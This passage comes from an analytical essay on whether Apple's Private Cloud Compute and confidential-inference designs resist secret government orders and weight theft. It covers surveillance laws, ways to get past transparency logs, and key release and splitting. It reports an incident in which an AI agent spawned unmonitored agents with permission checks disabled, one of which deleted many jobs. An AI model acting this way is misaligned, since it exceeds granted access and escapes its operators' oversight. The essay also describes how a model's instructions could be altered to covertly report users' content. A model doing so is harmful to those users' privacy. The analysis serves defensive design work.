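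A government spokesperson told Martin that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police and intelligence agencies. If the reported notice of September 2025 is the one in force, it will run until September 2027 unless the Home Secretary changes, renews or revokes it.

### Australia's ban on systemic weaknesses

Australia has a similar power with a firmer limit. Under a 2018 amendment to its Telecommunications Act, agencies can ask a company for voluntary help or issue a technical assistance notice, which requires the company to give help it can already provide. They need the approval of two ministers for a technical capability notice, which requires the company to build something new. Anyone who discloses a request or notice without authorisation can face five years in prison.

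Section 317ZG prohibits any notice that would make a company build a "systemic weakness" into a form of electronic protection or stop it from repairing one. The ban covers building new decryption capabilities and doing anything that makes encryption or authentication generally less effective.

The definition of "systemic weakness" is narrower than the term suggests. It covers a weakness that affects "a whole class of technology", with an exception for one introduced selectively into technology connected with a particular person. The law still forbids a selective weakness that is likely to endanger the security of anyone else's information. In the San Bernardino case, software tied to one phone might have fallen within the exception, but Apple would have answered that it could be adapted to other phones and so put everyone at risk.

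For PCC, the dispute would be over whether a modified server release affects only its target. Australian courts have not had to decide this. The government's first two annual reports on these powers, which did not cover the intelligence agencies, recorded law enforcement requests for voluntary help but no capability notices.

### Orders against AI developers

Governments can also try to compel an AI developer to change its model. In February 2026 the US Defense Department threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, according to a public statement by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The 1950 law lets the president direct private production for national defence. The department wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions on using its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the department designated it a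 supply-chain risk instead of invoking the Act, so no court had to decide whether the Act can force a developer to alter a model.

Green wrote on Cryptography Engineering that a company could, without a government order, program its AI agent to report suspected crimes and then pass the serious cases to the police. The US Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches restricts the government, so in theory it would not stop a company from doing this voluntarily. Green also mentioned British capability notices as a threat to private AI services, but the dispute he cited concerned Apple's other encrypted services.

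No government order concerning PCC, Google's Private AI Compute or Meta's Private Processing is publicly known. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because a British notice or a section 702 directive would be secret. Public descriptions of Apple's notice concern iCloud and come mostly from the press. Official confirmation of that notice came 21 months after the first newspaper report.

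## Whether the operator could comply, order by order

When a company tells a court that it cannot comply with an order, it may mean one of three things:

- The data does not exist.
- The data exists or soon will, but the company has no present means of obtaining it.
- Nobody could build a means of obtaining it.

Apple's case that it cannot comply is strongest for requests that PCC has already answered. According to Apple, a node deletes a request once it has returned the response, and new software installed under a later order could not recover the deleted text.

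Apple can say that it has no present means of reading the requests Clara will send tomorrow. A node has no remote shell or debugger, and the only logs and metrics that can leave it are those Apple has specified in advance. But this answer holds only for the current software and settings.

Apple does not claim that nobody could build a means of complying with an order. Users' devices accept any PCC software that Apple has approved and logged, and in June 2026 Apple emphasised that it keeps complete control over this software even in Google's data centres. That control keeps Google from changing the software, but it also makes Apple the obvious company to serve with an order. Apple promises only that outsiders will be able to inspect future software.

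The same distinction was central to the San Bernardino dispute. Apple had no tool for getting into the phone, but it could have built and signed one. Benlog's *On Apple and the FBI* (2016) predicted that Apple would prevent this by making the phone reject updates to its most sensitive software unless the update erased the user's data or someone had unlocked the phone first.

PCC nodes already nearly follow this rule for old data. Apple has to restart a node to install a new release, and the restart makes everything on the data volume unreadable. The rule doesn't protect future data, because the updated node starts receiving new requests.

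### Last month's requests

Suppose investigators obtain a warrant for everything Clara sent to PCC last month. Apple would only have to search its records, without changing any software or involving another company. If the nodes deleted her requests as promised, the search would find none of their text.

Apple may still have records of how people use PCC. Dittmar and colleagues noticed that heavy use could get a long-lived token blocked for one to two months, and suspect a periodic scan of usage triggers the block. Apple therefore probably keeps some count of each token's use, although blind signatures should prevent it from linking a token to Clara.

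Apple's photo verification service, Reference Image, leaves more data behind. Husain and Nguyen report that Apple's privacy notice allows the company to keep personal data, such as the sensor identifiers it receives from PCC, for as long as its business, a contract or the law requires. A warrant might therefore reveal that Clara's phone took a verified photograph, but not what the photograph shows.

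If the relay companies keep connection logs, investigators could also ask them when Clara's phone contacted PCC. The email she asked PCC to summarise is probably still in her mailbox, so investigators may be able to get it from her email provider with a warrant.

Answering such a warrant changes nothing in PCC, so neither the transparency log nor Clara's phone would reveal it. She would learn of it only if Apple, another company or the authorities told her.

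An order to stop deleting requests would in effect require Apple to write a new software release, because Apple has described no setting that makes a PCC node keep them. OpenAI could obey such an order in 2025 because its servers already stored conversations.

### One named user from now on

To intercept Clara's future requests, Apple would have to recognise and read them. The relay company knows her IP address and could tell Apple's load balancer which messages are hers. But unless Apple modified a node, it could not read the text, and the companies could report only when her phone contacts PCC and how much data it sends.

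Apple could instead put collecting software on some of the nodes and wait for Clara's requests to arrive by chance. Suppose it changed 10% of them and Clara sent 20 requests a day. On average, the changed nodes would receive two of her requests each day. The chance that they received at least one is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88, or 88%

Apple would have to change every node to collect all of Clara's requests without help from the relay. The software would handle everyone's requests and have to pick out hers, which would not be labelled with her name or address. It could search for prompts that mention her, then use the long-lived token inside a matching request to recognise other requests from the same device for several days. The search would also pick up other people with the same name, and colleagues who asked PCC to summarise an email from her.

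Employees at Apple and the relay company would know about the interception from the start. Outsiders could probably detect it only by finding the changed software, because steering one person's requests hardly affects system-wide statistics.

Apple's claim that it currently has no means of interception also depends on which settings it can change while a node runs. If one of these settings could send request data to a new destination, Apple would already have such a means and could use it without adding an entry to the log.

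### A release that disappears before publication

Apple could write a release that secretly copies requests, use it briefly and replace it before the binary is due. The order might run like this:

1. On day 0, Apple signs the release and logs its measurement. Users' devices now accept it.
2. From day 1 to day 60, the nodes copy requests and send them out through a new log field or network connection.
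3. On day 61, Apple replaces the release with an ordinary one.
4. On day 90, Apple's deadline for publishing the binary arrives.

Anyone watching the log could notice a new entry on day 0, but could not tell from the measurement what the release does. Apple's promise to publish binaries covers every production release and runs from the log entry, so taking the release out of service would not cancel it. Apple would have to publish the collecting code or leave a log entry with no published binary.

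By then, investigators would have 60 days of data. The log could expose the operation afterwards but would not have stopped it. If the engineers had disguised the data-collecting code as a bug, inspectors might miss it even after publication.

The order would involve the people who write, build, sign, log and deploy the software. *How Malicious Software Updates Endanger Everyone*, the American Civil Liberties Union's guide for developers, suggests a way to make sure more people find out. If a separate team inside the company rebuilds each release from source and compares the results, a government cannot secretly recruit the build team alone, because the other team would notice that the binaries differed.

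### A false node

Apple could also certify an ordinary computer as a PCC node and have it present the measurement of a harmless release. Certifying it would require either a ceremony with three Apple teams or secret use of the machines that hold the signing key. The staff who run the load balancer would also have to offer the computer to users' devices.

These controls are much weaker against an order than against a dishonest employee, because Apple's management can instruct everyone involved.

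Outsiders would see no unusual software in the log. EY might find the false certificate if it tested that certificate or the controls that should have prevented it, but its report would not appear until months later.

A single false node receives only a small share of all requests. To collect most of Clara's requests, Apple would still need the relay company's help or a way to mark her tokens.

### Changed software on the phone

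Apple writes the software on the user's device that performs all the checks on PCC nodes. Apple could sign an update that skips these checks, so that Clara's phone sends requests to any server Apple chooses. More simply, the update could send a copy of each request to investigators before encrypting the original for PCC. Clara would then be unprotected even if the nodes, certificates and log all worked correctly.

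Apple can also target such an update at one person. The ACLU explains that an iPhone installs an update only if Apple's signature covers that phone's identifier. An update signed for Clara's phone would not install on anyone else's.

Carrying out this order would require only the Apple employees who build, sign and distribute iPhone software. PCC's log covers the software on nodes, so it would contain no trace of the change. Dittmar and colleagues found that the Mac and iPhone they examined followed Apple's protocol, but research on ordinary releases cannot reveal an update that only one phone receives. Someone would have to examine Clara's phone, which might never happen.

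Benlog's proposed restriction on updates would not help Clara either, because it protects a locked phone that the police have seized, while she unlocks her own phone and installs the update herself.

A government could also order an update that goes to everyone but does nothing until investigators activate it. The ACLU imagines a photo app whose developer must add location tracking to every copy, on the promise that police will use it only with a warrant. Researchers would be much more likely to find such a function because they could obtain the same software.

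### New instructions for the model

If an AI agent can already read messages and contact outside services, Apple could use it for surveillance without writing new surveillance code, by adding an instruction such as "if the user discusses this organisation, include a summary in the next search query". The employees who write the agent's instructions would have to cooperate, as would whoever runs the service that receives the query.

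If the instructions are part of the measured software, people watching the log see a new entry at once. Otherwise the log may show no change. Researchers could repeat test questions and compare the answers, as Dittmar and colleagues did, but the system could send a secret report without changing its answer.

Apple has promised researchers access to live nodes. That access could help them find a reporting instruction if they can run the production model on realistic tasks and see everything it sends out.

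Matthew Green argues on Cryptography Engineering that no cryptographic method can protect users from an agent whose maker has told it to report them. He compares such reporting to a system Apple designed in 2021 to check users' photos for child sexual abuse material. He also cites the British regulator Ofcom's rules for encrypted messengers as evidence that governments already want this kind of detection.

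Writing the instruction would be easier than controlling what the model reports. The model might report a journalist who asks about the organisation, or miss a member who uses a nickname. A government that needed reliable evidence would probably prefer a copy of the messages.

### Orders on Google, Intel and NVIDIA

Running PCC on Google Cloud gives governments more companies to which they can issue orders. Google physically possesses the servers and makes the Titan security chip. Intel could certify a signing key made outside a real processor, and NVIDIA could do the same for a GPU. None of them can approve PCC software, but a fake server only has to present an approved measurement, which it can copy from the log.

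If a device requires valid statements from both Intel and Google, an order to Apple alone cannot produce a false Google Cloud node. But orders to Google and Intel might produce one without Apple's knowledge, in which case Apple could truthfully tell its users that it had received no order. Google would install the machine and supply the statement from its own chip, and Intel would certify the key behind the other statement. The two companies would also have to get past Apple's hardware ledger, perhaps by making the false machine imitate a server already listed there.

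All four companies are headquartered in California, as are the relay companies Cloudflare and Fastly. They are commercially independent, but American authorities could in principle serve orders on all of them. British or Australian authorities would probably find this harder.

Chip makers may also be harder to compel legally than operators. The surveillance laws described earlier mainly cover companies that carry or store communications, or have access to the equipment involved. Intel sells processors and does not run PCC, so it could argue that it is too remote from any suspect to be forced to help.

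Every additional company also makes a leak more likely. Suppose each person who knows about an order has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. If 20 people at Apple know, the chance of a leak is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18%

If 80 people across four companies know, it rises to about 55%. The real figures are unknown, and criminal penalties for disclosure would lower them.

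### The seven orders compared

| Order | Technical act | Who must cooperate | Who could notice, and how soon | Could Apple comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produce last month's requests | Search existing records | Apple | Nobody, from PCC itself | Not for the text, but possibly for some usage records |
| Intercept one user from now on | Recognise her requests and read them on a changed node | Apple, usually with a relay company | Their staff at once, outsiders only if they find the changed node | Not with present means, as far as Apple has disclosed them |
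| Use a collecting release briefly | Sign, log, deploy and withdraw it | Apple's software and operations staff | Log watchers see an entry at once, inspectors get the code up to 90 days later | Yes |
| Certify a false node | Certify a key made outside a real node | Three Apple teams and load balancer staff | Staff at once, EY in a report months later if at all | Yes, for Apple's own nodes |
| Change the phone's software | Sign an update that skips the check or sends a copy | Apple's iPhone software staff | Anyone who examines that phone, perhaps never | Yes |
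| Make the model report content | Change its instructions and provide a way out for the data | Apple's model staff and the receiving service | Log watchers at once if the instructions are measured, otherwise perhaps nobody | Probably, but unreliably |
| Order other companies to help | Forge the hardware statements a device requires | Google and Intel, possibly NVIDIA and Apple | Staff at each company at once, outsiders perhaps never | Not alone, for parts that need two outside vendors |

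### Whether a verifiable design defeats secret orders

A defender of PCC could accept that Apple can carry out most of these orders but argue that it could not do so secretly. The argument has four premises: Apple logs every change, someone examines the log, users' devices enforce the check, and the order does not cover the root of trust. If all four were true, a government that needed secrecy would gain little by ordering Apple to change PCC.

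The logging premise holds for the code on a node, provided that everyone sees the same log. Apple could show targeted phones a different version, because it runs the log itself and has announced no outside witnesses. The premise does not cover changes to the phone and may not cover some settings and instructions. A false node also adds no software to the log.

*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) describes a witness system designed for this kind of threat. A large group of independent organisations has to sign each log entry or software update before a device accepts it. The protocol combines their signatures into a single signature of about 100 bytes, which a phone can check almost as quickly as one from a single signer. In tests, it collected signatures from 8,000 witnesses in about two seconds.

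The required number of signatures determines how many witnesses a government would have to corrupt. Suppose there are nine witnesses and a phone requires seven signatures. To show Clara a false log while everyone else sees the real one, Apple needs seven signatures on each version. That makes 14 signatures from nine witnesses, so at least five witnesses must sign both. An honest witness would refuse to do this. For N witnesses and a requirement of T signatures, the minimum number who must cheat is

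2T − N

If the phone required only five signatures out of nine, one dishonest witness would be enough. Witnesses in several countries would be harder to coerce, since one government could not easily order all of them to sign.

Witnesses can be useful without understanding the software. Princeton CITP's *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency*, a post about the San Bernardino case, describes a hypothetical in which a government makes Apple sign a second version of iOS 11.2.1 that contains hidden access. Witnesses might not recognise the hidden access, but they would notice two different files with the same version number. Calling the second file "11.2.1fbi" would not conceal it, because they would see a signed release that hardly anyone had received.

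Someone then has to examine the suspicious release. Princeton CITP points to a backdoored random number generator in Juniper Networks routers, which an unknown attacker took over and changed for their own use. Nobody outside noticed for years. An examination may also come too late. If investigators need one month of Clara's requests, discovery on day 90 may embarrass the government, but the investigators will already have the data.

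The premise about devices is the weakest. Apple has published source code for the program that checks nodes, but it can replace that program with an update. A modified phone could also fail to report the change. Princeton CITP explains that phones cannot reliably detect the change by comparing records with other computers afterwards, because the new software can turn off the comparison or the attacker can block the phone's connection.

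Apple could strengthen this premise by having phones refuse any operating-system update that lacks enough witness signatures, which a phone could check offline. The ACLU also recommends letting users download updates anonymously from many sources, so that a company cannot easily send a special version to one person. Anonymous downloads would work only if Apple stopped tying each update's signature to a particular phone.

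An order to Apple could clearly reach the root of trust for Apple's original nodes. An order to Apple alone may fail for Google Cloud nodes, but coordinated American orders could reach every company involved.

The argument therefore applies mainly to a long-running secret change to the software on PCC nodes. A government that wants Clara's data would do better to order a change to her phone, because that change would be easier to target at her and harder for outsiders to discover.

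### One suspect and millions of users

PCC's design still gives Apple a legal argument. Unless Clara's requests can be steered to particular nodes, a software release that collects them has to run on every node to capture them all. A judge who might approve software for one suspect's phone could consider this disproportionate. British law requires the Home Secretary to consider the number of users affected, and Australian law forbids some weaknesses that endanger other people's security.

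A government would reply that Apple could run new software on every node without reading everyone's requests. If the software discarded all prompts except Clara's, investigators would receive only hers. Apple could answer that the software might select the wrong person, and that anyone who later took control of it could change whose prompts it kept. Courts would have to decide whether exposing users to these risks is itself a serious intrusion.

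The argument is also awkward for Apple, because the stronger the case that a server release would endanger everyone, the more reasonable a targeted phone update seems by comparison. The ACLU warned of this shift in 2018, saying that closing other routes into devices would make software updates more attractive to law enforcement.

### Public logs and secrecy duties

A secrecy duty could conflict with Apple's promise to publish its software. Suppose an order requires Apple to release software that collects user data and forbids it from revealing that the order exists. Apple would have to log the release's measurement, or users' phones would refuse to connect. If Apple published the binary without comment when it was due for publication, inspectors might find the code that collects data. If Apple withheld it, a logged release with no published binary would also attract attention.

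Apple could argue that this conflict prevents it from obeying both parts of the order. A government might respond that publishing the binary is a forbidden disclosure and order Apple to miss its publication deadline. No public court decision seems to have settled whether routine publication in a transparency log can violate a duty of secrecy.

Syta and colleagues compare witness signing to a "Ulysses pact", after the hero who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens. A company that cannot release software secretly is less useful to a government that demands secrecy. This protection works only if the company also cannot remove the witness requirement through a secret update.

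### An open order to redesign or withdraw PCC

A government could openly pass a law requiring AI services to keep requests for six months. Apple would then have to build a logging function or stop offering PCC in that country. The transparency log would record the new software, so users would know that they had lost their protection, but the log would not prevent the change.

Benlog raised this problem in 2016 in a discussion of whether Apple would be legally allowed to build phones that it could not help the FBI open. The same question applies to PCC. British officials who had required advance warning of changes could object before Apple added outside witnesses or removed its own ability to certify nodes.

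Apple could also withdraw PCC, as it withdrew Advanced Data Protection for British users. That withdrawal left stored data that Apple can decrypt. Switching off PCC would instead stop features such as email summaries from working, unless Apple moved them to the phone or an ordinary server. Investigators would gain nothing from the shutdown itself, but some users would probably turn to chatbots whose operators store their conversations.

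## Whether the design could protect model weights

PCC can delete a user's request after answering it, which leaves Apple little to hand over later. An AI developer can't delete its model weights in the same way, because it needs them whenever the model answers a question and whenever staff test the model or train it further. A usable copy therefore has to exist for as long as the model is in service.

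Another difference is that the developer owns the weights and decides which servers may load them, whereas a request belongs to the user, whose phone controls which servers may read it. A developer that wants to be unable to copy its own model therefore has to give up a power it already has.

| | A user's request | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | The user | The developer |
| How long it has to exist | Until the answer is complete | Often years |
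| Typical size | A few kilobytes | About a terabyte for a large model |
| Where it is readable | Briefly, on the node that answers | On all the servers that run the model |
| Who checks the server first | The user's device | A key service, usually under the developer's control |
| What happens after a loss | The user asks again | The developer has to train the model again |

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that systems like PCC can protect both model weights and users' prompts. If only the protected server can decrypt the weights, a thief has to break the same defences that guard the prompts.

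### How a server obtains the key

Apple's five requirements for PCC all concern users' data, and none of them covers keeping the weights secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) presents a design that can protect either or both. Pattern Labs is a security company that now calls itself Irregular. The protection of the weights depends on attested key release, which means handing a decryption key only to a machine that has proved which software it runs:

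1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the encrypted file in ordinary storage.
2. A server starts an approved program inside a TEE and copies the encrypted file into it.
3. The program creates a temporary pair of keys. The hardware signs a statement containing the program's measurement and the temporary public key.
4. A key service, which holds the key to the weights, checks the signature and looks for the measurement in its list of approved programs.
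5. If both checks succeed, the service encrypts the key to the temporary public key and sends it back.
6. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts the model.

The host computer passes these messages along but cannot read the key, because the temporary private key never leaves the TEE.

The rule for releasing the key to a server N is almost the same as the rule by which an iPhone accepts a PCC node:

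R(N) = Cert(c, k) ∧ Sig(k, s, m, p) ∧ (m ∈ P)

As before, the first two conditions mean that the hardware's certificate and signature are valid, and m is the measurement of the software. Only the last condition has changed. An iPhone checks that m is in L, the public append-only log, while the key service checks that m is in P, a list in its own settings. Anyone with permission to edit P can add a program that copies the weights.

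An editable list makes it possible to withdraw old software, but someone has to remember to do it. Suppose the developer retires a program because of a security flaw but leaves its measurement in P. An attacker can start the old version, break into it through the known flaw, and receive the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" ("enclave" is another word for a TEE).

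### The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic

Under the design, the developer, the user and the company that owns the servers should not have to trust one another. But a developer can choose to protect only the weights. The server company then decrypts each prompt before passing it to the protected program, so it could read every conversation even though the model is protected.

The protected program loads and runs a model but contains no secrets of its own. Anyone with a copy of the program could reverse-engineer it, so the developer must not hide a key or details of the model's architecture inside it. The developer can therefore publish the program without revealing the model. One program can also run many models, so it may rarely need to change.

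Users cannot rule out that a program built by the developer alone leaks their prompts, and the developer cannot rule out a leak of the weights if the cloud company builds it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to read the source code and confirm that the binary matches it. A reproducible build is the best way to do this. Without one, the parties can use analysis tools to compare the binary with the source, or adopt a program from an independent project that others have already checked.

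The most consequential choice is where to put the key service:

- The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient. But the cloud company can technically reach the keys, and so can anyone who takes over the developer's administrator account. In the paper's example, an intruder with such an account on Amazon's cloud finds the encrypted weights and the matching key, edits the key's access policy, and decrypts the model.
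- A key service on the developer's own machine keeps the key away from the cloud company. The developer then has to build a secure key service itself, connect it over an outside network, and write code that checks attestations correctly.
- A key service inside the TEE can create the key there and never let it out. This is the safest place, but some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key might exist only in the memory of a machine that has to stay on. Without a backup, a power failure could make the model unreadable for good.

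For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a server needs to load the weights. An intruder would then have few opportunities to request the key, though a server that crashed at night might have to wait for someone to reconnect the key service.

The paper covers only inference (running a finished model), not training, fine-tuning or research on the model's internals. It warns that an insecure backup of the weights may defeat the scheme. *OpenPcc* says that Anthropic has published neither binaries nor source code for such a system, so outsiders can assess only the design.

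### From a design to Security Level 5

In 2024 the research organisation RAND defined five security levels for model weights. Level 4 should withstand attacks by leading cyber-capable institutions, and Level 5 should withstand attacks by the most capable states. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at both levels, when it is available, on three conditions. The trusted execution environment (TEE) must resist physical attacks, the key must be created and kept inside it, and its code must be fixed in advance, audited and signed.

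Commercial hardware doesn't yet meet the first condition. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a later security guide, lists Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV among the products a company can buy. Both are vulnerable to the cheap memory attacks described earlier.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI developers to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Its advisers include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. The group's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

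In this draft, the weights are kept in "Weight Enclaves", which are whole isolated networks in guarded buildings. An enclave contains everything that needs direct access to the weights, including training and fine-tuning. It runs only tested and signed code, nobody may program interactively inside it, and sensitive operations need two people. A hardware device limits how fast data can leave. The surrounding network has no internet connection, so this system protects a model that a company uses internally, but unlike PCC it could not answer requests from millions of phones.

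Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme in the United States to reach the same level. Anthropic's published record shows how far there is to go:

- In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections with the release of Claude Opus 4, as Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes.
- In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed ten controls on weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by a second employee and hourly logins for privileged accounts. It excluded state attackers and sophisticated insiders from what these controls should stop.
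- ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the exclusions still applied that summer, and that Anthropic said no frontier developer could withstand such attackers. Anthropic also withheld caveats about six of the ten controls without identifying the six.

In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. In October it reported that it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to find out how much the security measures would slow its staff down. It also said it planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future. The prototypes did not focus on physical security.

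Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights, in order to detect tampering with the model's output. It might also limit how much of the weights a thief could smuggle out inside ordinary answers, because the answers would have to match what the model would have produced.

### A terabyte of weights and a 32-byte key

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, fills

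10¹² × 1 byte = 1 terabyte

A strong encryption key has 256 bits, or 32 bytes. The weights are about 31 billion times larger than the key that unlocks them.

Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of model weights because the weights are large. Suppose a research group's model has one terabyte of weights and produces 10,000 tokens per second, at about four bytes of text each. The group needs an outgoing connection of 40 kilobytes per second, and a thief who took over the whole connection would need about 290 days to copy the weights. A public service that produced 10 million tokens per second would need 40 megabytes per second, and the same theft would take about seven hours. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave. They suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers to save capacity.

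The limit does not protect the key, which would pass through the research group's connection in less than a thousandth of a second. The thief would still need the encrypted file, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic allow the developer to keep that file in ordinary cloud storage, outside any limit, because it is useless without the key. A developer that relies on both defences should therefore keep the encrypted file behind the limit.

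A thief can also steal the weights without obtaining the key. Someone who can add a measurement to P can have the key service deliver the key to a program that decrypts the weights and writes them to a disk. On the technical side, a government would therefore need to demand only the 32-byte key or one new entry in P.

### The cloud company

Attested key release protects model weights best against the company that owns the servers, as long as the developer does not use that company's key service. The company's administrators can copy the host's disk and memory, but they get only ciphertext.

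The cloud company would still have physical possession of the servers. An executive there could send a technician with an interposer to one of them, and the developer would have no guard in the building. Encrypting the stored weights would not prevent this attack.

Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that can block the host from accessing their memory without help from the main processor, and that resist tampering even in the parts that do the computation. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on a TEE in the main processor for this isolation. Chip companies need years to develop such features, so a laboratory that wants them in 2029 has to ask for them early.

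Large developers also use several cloud companies. elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* explains that Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Google and Microsoft since November 2025 and runs its models on three families of chips with different security designs. Weights are only as safe as the least secure chip or data centre that holds them. A developer that moved to its own data centres would no longer depend on the cloud companies, but it would have to guard the buildings itself. Anthropic added physical security to its goals in October as its own data centres grew.

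### Outside hackers

An outside hacker has no legitimate access to the servers, so the weakest points are usually the systems around the TEE. The hacker might steal an administrator's password and edit P. Breaking into the computers that build the protected program would be harder to notice, because the developer itself would then approve the malicious version.

A hacker could also copy the encrypted weights and decrypt them years later, if someone steals the key or mathematicians find a way to break the encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "harvest now, decrypt later". For the same reason, they advise against using one key for too many copies of a model. Changing the key afterwards protects new copies but not the one the hacker already has.

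Many hackers don't need a model's weights. In April 2026, according to ai.rud.is, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an access key. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, a model not yet on general release, but they never accessed its weights.

A competitor can train its own model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic counts an attempt as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and measurably improves the competitor's model at high-risk tasks such as hacking. Anthropic now shortens or paraphrases some of its model's visible reasoning to make the answers less useful for distillation, but it describes these defences as "not yet highly robust". It also expects that closing such routes will make stealing the weights more attractive.

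### A single insider

PCC's ban on privileged access targets the operator's own administrators. Anthropic's published protections make an exception for many of the same people, whom Anthropic calls sophisticated insiders. In its February report, Anthropic defined them as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access, which presumably includes most of the engineers who keep the model running.

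Attested key release could protect the weights even from engineers who can restart servers and read logs, because they still can't read the TEE's memory. To steal the weights without help, an engineer would have to get a malicious program approved or obtain the key from the key service. If both actions require a second person's approval, a single dishonest employee can't do either, provided that the second person examines what they approve.

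The insider may also be software. In an incident described on ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster of machines with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs. No monitoring covered these agents, and Anthropic discovered them only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this. If an agent can act with an employee's permissions, a rule that requires two approvals must prevent the same agent from giving both.

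### The developer's own government

The defences so far assume that the developer wants to keep the weights secret. A government can order the developer to use its own authority, whether by disclosing the key or by approving new software. For the developer to answer truthfully that it cannot comply, three things would have to be true:

1. No readable copy of the weights survives training.
2. No single party can release the key or approve software that would reveal the weights.
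3. Staff can still do their research under these restrictions.

If the research premise fails, the developer will probably keep a readable copy for its researchers, and the government can ask for that copy instead.

### Whether a readable copy survives training

Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention two ways to keep a developer from accessing its own model's weights. The developer can train the model on well-protected servers, encrypt the weights and destroy every readable copy. Or it can train the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), so that no readable copy exists outside it.

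The first option depends on finding every copy. A training run saves the unfinished model at intervals so that a crash doesn't waste weeks of work. If it saved one every hour for 90 days, it would produce 2,160 copies, and the last of them would be almost as good as the finished model. Staff may also have made smaller versions for testing. The developer can show a court that it deleted the files it knew about but cannot prove that nobody has another copy.

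Training inside a TEE would solve this problem, but thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly during training, and every connection between them needs encryption. Thiergart and colleagues' open questions include the supply of suitable chips and whether the necessary checks are practical for training. Their design confines each Weight Enclave to one site, so sites that train a model together would have to exchange large files on encrypted disks, perhaps once a day.

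Even a perfect lock leaves the developer with its training data, its code and its computers, so a government could order it to train the model again. The cost of that falls over time. RAND reports in a study of algorithmic secrets that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion in computing would cost

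$1 billion / 2³ = $125 million

to match two years later. Locking the weights would delay such a government and impose a cost on it, but the delay would shrink with every improvement in training methods. The methods themselves also need protection, because someone who steals them can build a similar model without the weights.

### Splitting the key

A developer can divide the key among several people so that none of them has it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Someone picks a random number, here 3, and calculates a share for each person x, keeping only the remainder after division by 11:

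f(x) = 7 + 3x mod 11

f(1) = 10, f(2) = 2, f(3) = 5

The first two people can subtract the first share from the second to get 2 − 10 = −8, which is equivalent to 3. That is the random number, and subtracting it from the first share gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. The first person alone has only 10, which fits every possible secret equally well. Requiring three people instead of two means adding another random number, multiplied by x², to the formula.

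In attested key release, each key holder separately checks the server's statement and encrypts their share to the temporary public key, so the shares are combined only inside the TEE. If the holders combined them on an ordinary computer, whoever controlled it would get the whole key.

The number of shares required affects both theft and recovery. Suppose there are five holders, and each has a 2% chance per year of losing their share and a separate 2% chance of giving it to a thief. If these events are independent, the yearly risks are:

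| Shares required | Losing the key for good | Theft of the key |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | Almost zero | 9.6% |
| Three of five | 0.008% | 0.008% |
| Five of five | 9.6% | Almost zero |

If retraining the model would cost $1 billion, requiring all five shares creates an expected loss of $96 million a year, compared with about $78,000 for requiring three of five. The retrained model would also have different weights, so the developer would have to repeat its safety tests. A secret backup would remove the risk of losing the key, but the government could then order the developer to hand it over.

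People cannot approve every restart of every server, so each holder would probably run a program that checks the server's statement and sends the share automatically. The important approval is then for changes to P, which need the same threshold. If one manager could add a program to everyone's list, five careful holders would release their shares to it without noticing anything wrong.

A government order also breaks the assumption that two people will act independently. Thiergart and colleagues require two people for operations on weights and suggest splitting knowledge of a key between them. This helps against a dishonest employee, but both people work for the same company, so an order to that company applies to both.

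Holders in different countries would be harder to coerce. With a threshold of three, a developer could choose two holders in the United States, two in a second country and one in a third. No government could then collect three shares inside its borders. If one government forbade its holders to cooperate, the remaining holders could still run the model. However, the developer's government might prohibit this arrangement in advance, particularly if it considered the model important to national security.

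Protecting weights against foreign states may give the developer's own government a larger role. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out foreign agents, and think developers may need government help through classified contracts or new laws. Government officials could end up deciding who is trustworthy enough to hold a share.

### Research on a model that nobody can copy

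Researchers usually write a few lines of code, look at the result and change the code. Thiergart and colleagues prohibit this inside a Weight Enclave, where each new version has to be tested and signed first. Suppose researchers want to run 50 new experiments a day, and three people have to spend 20 minutes checking each one:

50 × 3 × 20 minutes = 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours of checking per day

That would occupy more than six people full time. Tired reviewers might start approving experiments without reading them, and the threshold would lose its value.

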